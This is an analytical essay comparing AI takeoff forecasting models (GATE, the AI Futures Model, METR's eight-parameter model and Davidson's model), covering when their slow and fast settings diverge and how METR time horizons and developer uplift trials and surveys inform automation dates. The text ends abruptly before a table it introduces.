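A social planner, an imaginary single decision-maker, divides that output between consumption and investment to maximize a representative household's welfare over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

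The feedback in GATE runs through the economy. AI raises output, and higher output pays for more chips and more research. AI systems don't directly improve AI software, so GATE lacks the software feedback loop that drives the fastest forecasts. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) notes that software efficiency in GATE could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate like 1,000%.

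Full automation arrives in 2034 with GATE's median parameters, according to *AI Futures Model*. This is only about six years later than in the central re-run of Davidson's model, although GATE's default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP is roughly 16,000 times higher. Letting AI systems use more computation while they work covers 2.5 orders of magnitude of the gap between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and this requirement. Effective training compute has to grow about eightfold a year to close the rest of the gap by 2034, which the planner achieves through enormous investment. Two models can thus give fairly similar dates for very different reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

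### When GATE's automation paths separate

Epoch AI's documentation for GATE lists the parameters that seem to matter most, which are the computing power needed for full automation, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. Unlike Davidson, Epoch defines the gap as the part of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the starting computing power and the amount needed for full automation over which AI gradually takes over tasks. The default is 55%, and Epoch considers values from 40% to 80% plausible. Until that stretch begins, extra computing power automates no new tasks, and the automated share stays at its starting value of about 10% of all tasks in the economy.

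The table below gives the results of the paper's formula for three values of the gap, with everything else at the default. Effective compute here includes the benefit of extra computation when a model is run, so the starting point is about 10^28.2 FLOP.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Abrupt (gap of 40%) | Default (gap of 55%) | Gradual (gap of 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28.2 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
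| 10^30.5 | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| 10^32 | 10% | 32% | 53% |
| 10^34 | 48% | 62% | 74% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As in Davidson's model, the gradual setting starts ahead, reaching 38% before the other two begin to rise. The default and abrupt settings are indistinguishable until effective compute passes about 10^30.6 FLOP, and at 10^32 they differ by a factor of three. An observer who saw no new automation over several years of rapid growth in computing power might conclude that AI had stalled, but a short, abrupt takeoff would look the same at that stage.

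The years in which these differences appear depend on investment. The planner builds up computing power at a different speed under each setting, so two runs can reach the same effective compute in different years.

GATE can optionally model investors who are unsure whether AI can ever do every task. A user can specify several automation paths that are identical until one of them reaches its ceiling. If AI stalls at 30% of tasks in one world and continues to 100% in another, no measurement of the automation fraction could distinguish the two worlds before AI passes 30%.

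Epoch gives an example in which investors see a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80% and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes 50%, they rule out the lowest limit. In the documentation, they then divide its 50% probability equally between the other two possibilities, giving 55% and 45%, while the formula in the paper gives 60% and 40%. In both versions, investors learn nothing as AI approaches a limit, then learn a great deal as soon as AI passes it. Real investors would probably get some warning, because progress on hard tasks might slow down before it stopped. GATE also assumes that the most optimistic path investors consider is the true one, so they can underestimate how far automation will go but never overestimate it.

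### When output separates

Potlogea and Ho compared the default version of GATE with one that includes three obstacles: research pays off less, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and people whose tasks AI takes over can't switch to other tasks.

On the default setting, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do between 50% and 70% of them. With the obstacles included, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, so a difference of at least eight percentage points at 40% automation would be obvious.

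Judging from the equations, a difference in output could appear earlier. The next table isolates one of the obstacles, the inability to change tasks. It shows the maximum output with unlimited AI workers on automated tasks and a fixed stock of physical capital, as a multiple of the maximum at 10% automation. All other values are GATE's defaults.

| Tasks AI can do | People can change tasks | People can't change tasks | Ratio |
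|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| 40% | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 2.64 | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 12.0 | 4.5 | 2.66 |

At 20% automation, the two ceilings differ by only 8%. If that automation took several years, annual growth would differ by a percentage point or two, which a recession or a boom could hide. The difference would be much harder to miss at 30% to 40% automation, so output in GATE distinguishes these settings from around 30% automation.

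Slow and fast takeoffs would probably diverge later in the real economy than in GATE. In the model, AI can replace people in physical tasks without robots, and businesses adopt new technology without delay. The world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default run, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. But GATE also leaves out productivity growth from other technologies, which would raise output.

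Davidson treats economic growth as a lagging indicator for similar reasons. He distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its effects, and measures the latter by how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Regulation or equipment shortages could delay the effects for decades after the capabilities exist. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed.

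In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub objects to another assumption that affects the timing, which is GATE's use of one constant for how well some tasks can substitute for others. Golub expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves. AI that does routine work makes experienced professionals more productive, but more capable AI might later supervise or replace them. He thinks this could significantly alter GATE's predictions. Such a change would also weaken the case for using early output data to choose between settings, because a substitution rate estimated at 20% automation might no longer apply at 60%. New kinds of work could have a similar effect, but GATE leaves them out because its list of tasks is fixed.

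### Investment separates first, but is harder to interpret

Because the planner looks ahead, investment responds to automation that hasn't happened yet. With the default settings, the planner puts 24% of world output, or about $25 trillion, into AI in the first year. This falls to around 15% if returns to research are lower and investors doubt that AI can do more than 30% of tasks. Investment in the two cases differs by a factor of 1.6 at the start, when AI does the same share of tasks in both.

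Spending is so high because AI could eventually do all the work people are paid for, which earns them roughly $50 trillion a year worldwide. If heavy investment brings full automation forward even slightly, the planner gains more than the investment costs. The lower return to research makes little difference on its own, and most of the drop to 15% comes from uncertainty about how far automation can go.

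Neither setting describes the world of 2025, when a $500 billion commitment to AI infrastructure counted as exceptional. The planner can choose any level of investment from the first day, and nothing in the model forces that choice to match actual spending. Other forecasters check that their models fit the past before they compare futures, and GATE's settings fail that test. Epoch AI's *impact report 2025* (2025) lists calibration with real data as further work. The default has also varied. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, put its initial investment at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion, which is already almost half of the way from 24% to 15%.

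Potlogea and Ho take the huge gap between simulated and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they think GATE may be missing something investors can see. Expected regulation, taxes on unusually high profits and the cost of robots could hold investment down. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt GATE's assumption that its planner has perfect foresight.

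The predicted order of events still holds. If investors anticipate automation, spending on chips and data centres should rise before output does. But high spending shows only what investors expect, and they may be wrong. Golub points out that companies competing for a market that one of them might dominate could invest more than is good for society. A boom in AI investment could therefore occur before either a slow or a fast takeoff.

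### The fast takeoffs that GATE leaves out

GATE has preset slow, median and fast settings, based on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of estimates for its parameters. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review published by Epoch AI, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that he tried the fast setting and found it much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. He couldn't find parameter values that matched his views, and he thinks the model in effect ignores what happens when AI becomes faster or more capable than people.

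GATE's equations support much of Greenblatt's criticism. Once AI can do every task that people do, further training has no value in the model, so the planner stops allocating computing power to it. Epoch accepts that the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. Greenblatt also notes that GATE doesn't separate the computing power used for research experiments from the rest, although he believes that companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. GATE therefore doesn't represent the disputed possibility that scarce computing power would block a software feedback loop.

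Because of these omissions, comparing GATE's slow and fast runs can't show when a world with a self-reinforcing loop in AI research would begin to differ from one without it. The runs differ in how soon AI takes over existing work and how much the economy grows as a result.

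## Simulations of automated AI research: the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which simulates the software feedback loop that GATE leaves out. Unlike Davidson's model, it treats coding and research taste as separate skills. It also estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating AI's measured performance on coding tasks, whereas Davidson's estimate derives from comparisons with the human brain.

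Slow and fast settings of the AI Futures Model can start to give different predictions at two points. Before AI automates coding, the predictions depend mainly on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last, and after AI automates all AI research, they depend mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* counts 33 parameters in the model, and the model's forecasters could base only some of them on data.

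### From automated coding to superintelligence

The simulated company divides its programmers and some of its computing power among coding tasks. As effective compute grows, the share of these tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so even if AI did 80% of them instantly, coding labour would rise at most about elevenfold. Additional labour also has diminishing returns, because doubling the number of people and AI systems working in parallel doesn't halve the time a project takes, so an elevenfold increase in labour makes coding only about 3.3 times as fast.

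Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by how much the company learns from each, and it improves software according to the growth law. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding ability and research taste.

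The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace all the programmers at a present-day company while using 5% of the company's computing power. AC's arrival date depends mostly on the current doubling time of AI's time horizon, on whether later doublings get easier, and on the time horizon that full coding automation requires.

The equations stay the same at AC, but programmers no longer limit progress. Further gains in coding then matter less, because experiments still need chips and someone still has to choose which experiments to run. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would speed up software research by about 15 times in the model. The forecasters' 90% range for this maximum speedup runs from 2 to about 200 times.

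The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research with research taste equal to the best human researcher's. The stage's length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, and how fast that taste improves.

From SAR onwards, AI research no longer needs people, and its pace depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This stage ends near the limits of intelligence, but the forecasters usually measure takeoff only up to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

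### Why research taste matters late

The forecasters expect any very fast takeoff to come mainly from better research taste. A company with unlimited programmers would soon run short of chips for experiments, but if its taste became five times better, it would get five times as much from every experiment it ran.

Taste alone produces acceleration if m is greater than β, where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles and β, as before, describes how fast new ideas become harder to find. Lifland's original median values were about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β. At these values, a tenfold improvement in software makes taste about 1.8 times as good, but the next tenfold improvement requires about twice as much cumulative research effort. If chips and coding stay fixed, each doubling of AI's uplift to research then takes 20% longer than the last.

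The uncertainty around these medians is wide. In 38% of runs with Lifland's original parameters, taste alone made each successive doubling faster. AI went from AC to superintelligence in under one year in 26% of runs and in under three years in 43%, so at least some of the takeoffs shorter than three years happened without this acceleration. They were possible because the simulated company also gained chips and better coding. Lifland's own forecast was faster than the model's, at 30% for under one year and 60% for under three, partly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

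If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last in one run and 1.2 times as long in another, their paces differ by a factor of 1.7 after one doubling. Observers could therefore see the difference soon after full automation. They would see almost no difference before AC, because the model assumes that AI replaces only researchers whose research taste is worse than its own.

The next table shows the effect under the model's original assumption that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

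| Share of human researchers whose taste AI exceeds | Company's average taste, relative to having no AI |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 |
| 16% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.12 |
| 84% | 1.46 |
| 98% | 2.14 |
| 99.9% | 3.38 |

AI that matches the median researcher raises the company's average taste by only 12%. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI reaches this level when it makes coding about ten times as fast. Two settings with very different values of m can therefore produce almost the same research pace until coding is largely automated. The difference might appear even later in a real company, where AI would have to surpass the few top researchers who set the direction for everyone else.

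Forecasters can try to measure AI's research taste directly before companies rely on it, but the measurement would have to be accurate. In August 2026 the project's forecasters gave new estimates of how quickly taste improves and how far the best researchers exceed the median. If β keeps its original value, these estimates imply an m/β of roughly 0.9 for Lifland, 1.1 for Brendan Halstead and 1.2 for Kokotajlo. Acceleration requires a value above 1, so their central estimates fall on both sides of the threshold even though they use the same model and discuss the same evidence.

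The available measurements of research taste also conflict. Lifland and Halstead used preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. AI models have done worse on more open-ended tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

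Choosing a research direction is more like designing an evaluation than answering a question with a known solution. The November results therefore suggest that AI's taste at AC could be lower than its performance on checkable tasks implies, which would lengthen the stage between AC and SAR. They are weaker evidence about m, which depends on how fast scores rise from one AI model to the next.

### Whether early arrival means fast takeoff

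In this model, runs that automate coding early are more likely to have a fast takeoff. With Lifland's original parameters, 17% of all runs had doublings that shortened at least as sharply as in the project's older AI 2027 model, compared with 35% of the runs in which AI could fully automate coding by 2027, under a stricter definition than AC.

Lifland told AXRP that if full coding automation arrives within a year, it must have needed relatively little additional computing power and algorithmic progress, so the remaining distance to superintelligence is probably shorter too. The AI Futures Model also includes a correlation between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast its research taste improves.

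Part of the link arises because growth in chips and research staff slows during the 2030s in the simulation, so a takeoff that starts later proceeds more slowly. Halstead tested this after a reader noticed that making time-horizon doublings harder lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. He delayed AC to around the start of 2040, once by making later doublings harder and once by lengthening the current doubling time. Takeoff took four years and two months in both cases, so the parameters affected it mainly by changing its starting date.

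Kokotajlo doubts that takeoff should be faster if AC arrives early. He argues that if AC comes late, companies will have accumulated vast computing power by then, and the first methods to reach AC will probably use it inefficiently, which leaves room for rapid improvement. In Davidson's model, too, takeoff can be faster when full automation comes later.

The disagreement affects how much an observer can learn from early data. If Lifland is right, rapid progress towards AC is also evidence of a fast takeoff afterwards, but if Kokotajlo is right, it may be only weak evidence about the later stages. Davidson is in between, since he thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out only the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks.

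### Why the AI 2027 model was faster

The earlier model behind the AI 2027 scenario used the superhuman coder as its milestone, which is more demanding than AC. To qualify, an AI had to match the company's programming workforce if it were 30 times as large, with every programmer as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. With median parameters, the AI 2027 model put this milestone in January 2027 if time-horizon doublings got easier, and in September 2028 if they didn't. The AI Futures Model put it in December 2031.

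About two years of this delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding. The older model assumed that an AI with an uplift of 2 would keep software improving twice as fast indefinitely, even as new ideas became harder to find. A programming error had also made early uplift too high. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power in experiments, and revised estimates of time-horizon growth each added about a year.

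The older model calculated takeoff by estimating how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then dividing that time by how much AI speeds up the work. In an example Lifland gave from memory, people alone would need three years to get from the superhuman coder to the next milestone, and AI makes them five times as fast, so the step takes about seven months. He considers the human-only estimates the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone for them.

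This method held the supply of chips fixed, and each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The newer model gives lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. Its estimate of how quickly research taste improves makes acceleration less likely, while growing computing power keeps progress going when the software feedback loop is weak.

The forecasters say these changes to the model moved their forecasts more than new evidence had since AI 2027. New data then moved the forecasts in the opposite direction. In their first 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Lifland's median date for AC had moved from early 2032 to mid 2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than he had expected.

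### Whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier

One parameter of the AI Futures Model determines how much harder or easier each doubling of AI's time horizon is than the one before. METR found that varying it alone could move the predicted arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049. At a value of 1, each doubling needs the same proportional increase in effective compute. At 0.9, each doubling needs 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last, so the time horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress.

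Lifland gives two reasons to expect values below 1. First, AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and steady exponential growth would never reach infinity. Second, he thinks AI may need many new skills to move from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but few to move from a 100-year project to a 500-year one. An AI that can do a 100-year project must already be able to plan, notice mistakes and correct them.

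The argument that the time horizon eventually becomes infinite doesn't establish when the curve will start to bend. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and put the infinite time horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland agreed that this was an unavoidable problem for now. He had set the parameter mainly from his intuitions about the relative difficulty of long tasks and had given past data only a little weight.

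Past data offer limited support for a bend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted AI models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Outside this range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress could speed up while AI crosses an easy part of the scale, even if doublings don't generally get easier.

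Another possible cause of the acceleration since 2024 is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation, because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up and nobody expects those to become infinite. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, as reinforcement learning came to take up most of the training budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, listed a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 as one possible path.

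The parameter matters less when the current doubling time is shorter. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, AC arrived in 2029 if doublings got easier and in 2034 if they didn't. When he used a doubling time of about four months, AC arrived in 2030 even with steady exponential growth.

An invented example shows when the difference would become visible. AI's time horizon starts at one working week, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows at a constant rate. The table gives the number of months until AI reaches each time horizon.

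| Time horizon | Doublings stay equally hard | Each needs 10% less progress | Each needs 20% less progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| One working year | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| 100 working years | 49 | 29 | 19 |

The time horizon required for AC matters as much as the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo has said it is unclear whether a horizon of one month would be enough or AC would need one of 100 years. The three settings give almost the same date if a month is enough, but their dates differ by up to two and a half years if AC needs 100 years. The example leaves out the slowdown in computing power that widens the model's own range to two decades.

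After a year, the time horizon in the 10% setting is only 1.3 times as long as in the constant setting. After about 18 months, the ratio passes 2.3, the possible systematic error that ErnestScribbler found. By then, AI in the faster setting has a time horizon of one working year, which is Kokotajlo's current requirement for AC. Measurements of the time horizon's level would therefore distinguish the two settings only around the time AI automates coding.

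The doubling time gives an earlier signal. In the 10% setting, it falls from 4 months to 2.8 in the first year. Observers would need several new AI models to estimate it and would also have to rule out faster growth in effective compute as the cause of the drop.

Lifland suggested another early sign, based on the curve METR fits to show how AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If AI is gaining general skill at long projects, the curve should flatten before the time horizon becomes infinite, because length would matter less. He told AXRP that this didn't seem to be happening yet. Unlike the parameter, the curve's shape is measurable if METR has enough long tasks.

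### The limits of METR's measurements

METR reports time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. Fitting the curve requires some tasks that are too hard for the AI, because tasks it can do don't show the upper limit of its ability.

By early 2026, METR was running out of such tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and in its February progress report METR (2026) described even its expanded set as nearly saturated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

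With few hard tasks, the results also depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, and the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the estimates by 28 to 47%.

The choice of tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task set in January, the doubling time for AI models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times hardly change when human completion times are treated differently, but this doesn't rule out an effect from changing the tasks.

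Long tasks are expensive to add to METR's benchmark because each doubling of the time horizon roughly doubles the paid time for each human attempt. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the measurements, said that METR had spent several researcher-years collecting an incomplete set of results from people. Kokotajlo feared that METR would have to give up by 2027, when forecasters would most want to know whether time horizons were still growing exponentially or shooting towards infinity.

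In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding open-ended tasks and much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The slowdown Kokotajlo had expected hadn't appeared.

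The new doubling time doesn't show whether doublings are getting easier. Assuming version 1.1's estimate of 131 days (4.3 months) was correct in January, the doubling time should have fallen to about 3.3 months by November if each doubling needs 10% less progress than the last, or stayed at 4.3 months if doublings remain equally hard. The reported value lies between these predictions. The January and November measurements use different tasks and average over long periods, and either could explain a difference of this size.

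Critics also doubt that the measured tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

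If AI's time horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter, forecasters could correct for this by changing the time horizon that AC requires, and the disagreement over the curve's shape would remain. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company can't show whether this will continue, but if it does, coding automation will arrive later than any forecast based on METR's trend alone predicts.

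### METR's eight-parameter model

METR's Thomas Kwa published a simpler model in February 2026, partly because he thought the AI Futures Model depended too much on time horizons. His model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the efficiency of AI software was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and it calculates the fraction of AI research that is automated directly from effective compute.

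Let C be computing power, S software efficiency and f the automation fraction. The odds that AI can do a task, f/(1−f), follow the rule

f/(1−f) = (CS/E)^v

where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all AI research tasks, and v determines how quickly further progress automates the rest. As in Amdahl's law, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and their labour, together with computing power, improves software according to the growth law.

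METR assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks at the start of 2026. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, though this range is only a guess. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most runs have produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output as today.

The following table gives a rough calculation from METR's equations. It starts from 37.5% automation in January 2026, varies only v, and sets the other parameters to the middle of METR's ranges.

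| Start of year | Fast automation (4.5-fold gain) | Middle (17-fold gain) | Slow automation (67-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 76% | 59% | 52% |
| 2028 | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| 2029 | 99% | 88% | 77% |
| 2030 | above 99% | 94% | 84% |
| Date of 99% automation | early 2029 | early 2033 | about 2038 |

In October 2026, automation is roughly 68% in the fast setting and 48% in the slow setting. Even at the start of 2029, when the fast setting reaches 99% automation, its software is improving only 1.3 times as fast as in the slow setting. An observer who measured only the pace of software progress could miss the difference between the settings until AI did nearly all the research.

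Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is below all three paths, but it counts work that AI did, while the model counts tasks that AI could do. Until someone measures what AI could do, a 20-point difference in the model's predictions may not be detectable.

In METR's sensitivity analysis, v and β affect the date of 99% automation most. The split between labour and computing power matters surprisingly little, because automation multiplies labour while the supply of chips also grows quickly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion is too strong for his own model, because a slow value of v within his range delays even 99% automation beyond 2036.

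Kwa deliberately makes several conservative assumptions: AI never automates the last fraction of research, no task can replace another, and time-horizon growth can't accelerate by itself. He also leaves out research taste as a separate skill, so the model can't show whether taste would produce a fast takeoff after full automation. It also ignores how a growing economy would affect investment in AI. The model agrees with the AI Futures Model on dates in the early 2030s but not on what happens next, and the two forecasts share many guesses about growth in chips and staff.

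### How retraining slows the fastest takeoffs

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project calibrated its model to uplift and revenue and changed how the model treats new algorithms. In the original version, every software improvement helped with research immediately. The revised version simulates the leading company's training run, so a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained an AI with it.

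The training delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Suppose the first doubling of uplift after full automation takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take 13 months. If retraining keeps any doubling from taking less than two months, the ten take 23 months. In a slow setting where each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the minimum has no effect, and ten doublings take more than eight years.

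Halstead set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his runs, in case the model leaves out other, unknown steps that researchers can't speed up. He also shortened many of the longest takeoffs, because the model omits AI's contribution to designing and producing chips. Both changes are judgements, and they narrow the range of his forecast.

The final table compares when different settings begin to give different predictions in each of the four models, including Davidson's and GATE. The date for time horizons comes from the invented example, which starts in November 2026.

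| Model | Settings compared | Deciding parameter | Automation when they separate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, 2025 re-run | Central and conservative | Growth of effective compute and distance to full automation | 50% and about 15% of AI research tasks | End of 2027 |
| GATE | Default and abrupt | Width of the compute gap | 32% and 10% of tasks in the economy | At 10^32 FLOP of effective compute; the year depends on investment |
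| AI Futures Model, before AC | Time-horizon doublings stay equally hard or get 10% easier | Progress needed for each doubling | Nearly all coding in the faster setting | About May 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, after SAR | Doublings of uplift get shorter or longer | Growth of research taste relative to the difficulty of ideas | All AI research | After the first doubling beyond SAR, which Kokotajlo expected in 2031 as of December 2025 and sooner since |
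| METR's simpler model | Fast and slow automation | Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | 68% and 48% of AI research tasks | October 2026 |

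## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

The AI Futures Project now prefers uplift to time horizons for forecasting the Automated Coder (AC), because its forecasters find it easier to say how much uplift AC requires. Measuring today's uplift is harder. Estimates from late 2025 and early 2026 range from 1.04 to 4, depending on who took part and on whether researchers timed the work or asked people how much faster they were.

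### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

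The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, an uplift of 0.84. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The programmers had to define each task before the coin flip. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or proposed code changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these factors were specific to the setting, in which programmers worked on large, mature projects they knew very well. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date, but the programmers' mistaken beliefs still matter for interpreting surveys.

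METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks these figures are too low. Some programmers declined to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Timing also became less reliable, because programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

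The withheld tasks could make the measured uplift too low. As a rough calculation, suppose AI cuts the time for submitted tasks by 4% and makes withheld tasks ten times as fast, as in that programmer's example. If the withheld tasks would have filled a fifth of all working hours without AI, the true uplift is 1.27, compared with 1.04 measured on submitted tasks. For the true uplift to be 2, they would have to fill more than half of those hours. METR believes the problem affected only a minority of tasks, although these may have been long ones. The calculation also leaves out the programmers who refused to take part.

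A reanalysis supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So programmers could partly predict which tasks AI would help with, and those are the tasks they tended to withhold from the trial. But AI gave only a modest speedup even on the tasks of this kind that did enter the trial.

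METR could instead tell each participant to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder and the estimate less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. However, any trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they will become harder to find as uplift rises.

### Staff surveys

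Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. Lifland and colleagues report that coding uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The second figure is a geometric mean, which suits multipliers (the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4).

The main weakness of these surveys is that people judge their own speed badly. Programmers in the 2025 trial believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their true uplift would be about 2.7. But there is no strong reason to expect the same error, because Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than the trial's participants and work for a company that sells it.

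Survey design also adds uncertainty. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended larger samples and finer answer options, which would reduce random error but wouldn't correct a bias that all the staff share.

Forecasters can try to avoid the bias by using the trend instead of the level. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus one. In the Anthropic surveys, this quantity rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Part of the increase came from Mythos Preview, a model whose capability was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

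Lifland and colleagues argue that the bias would have to grow considerably over time to change this picture. That is true if staff exaggerate the gain from AI by a constant proportion, so that a real gain of 10% feels like 25% and a real gain of 120% feels like 300%. But if they overestimate uplift itself by a factor of 1.5, the first survey's 1.25 corresponds to a real uplift of about 0.83, which is a slowdown. Uplift minus one is then negative at the start, so it has no doubling time. The trend depends heavily on the small gain in the first survey, which is hard to measure.

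### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project's simplest forecasting method has three parameters: present uplift U, the doubling time D of uplift minus one, and the uplift that AC requires, U_AC. The time until AC is

T = D · log₂[(U_AC − 1)/(U − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 for AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That would take 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. He chose a longer doubling time than the surveys suggest partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

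The following table applies the formula to other estimates of present uplift, starting in mid-August 2026.

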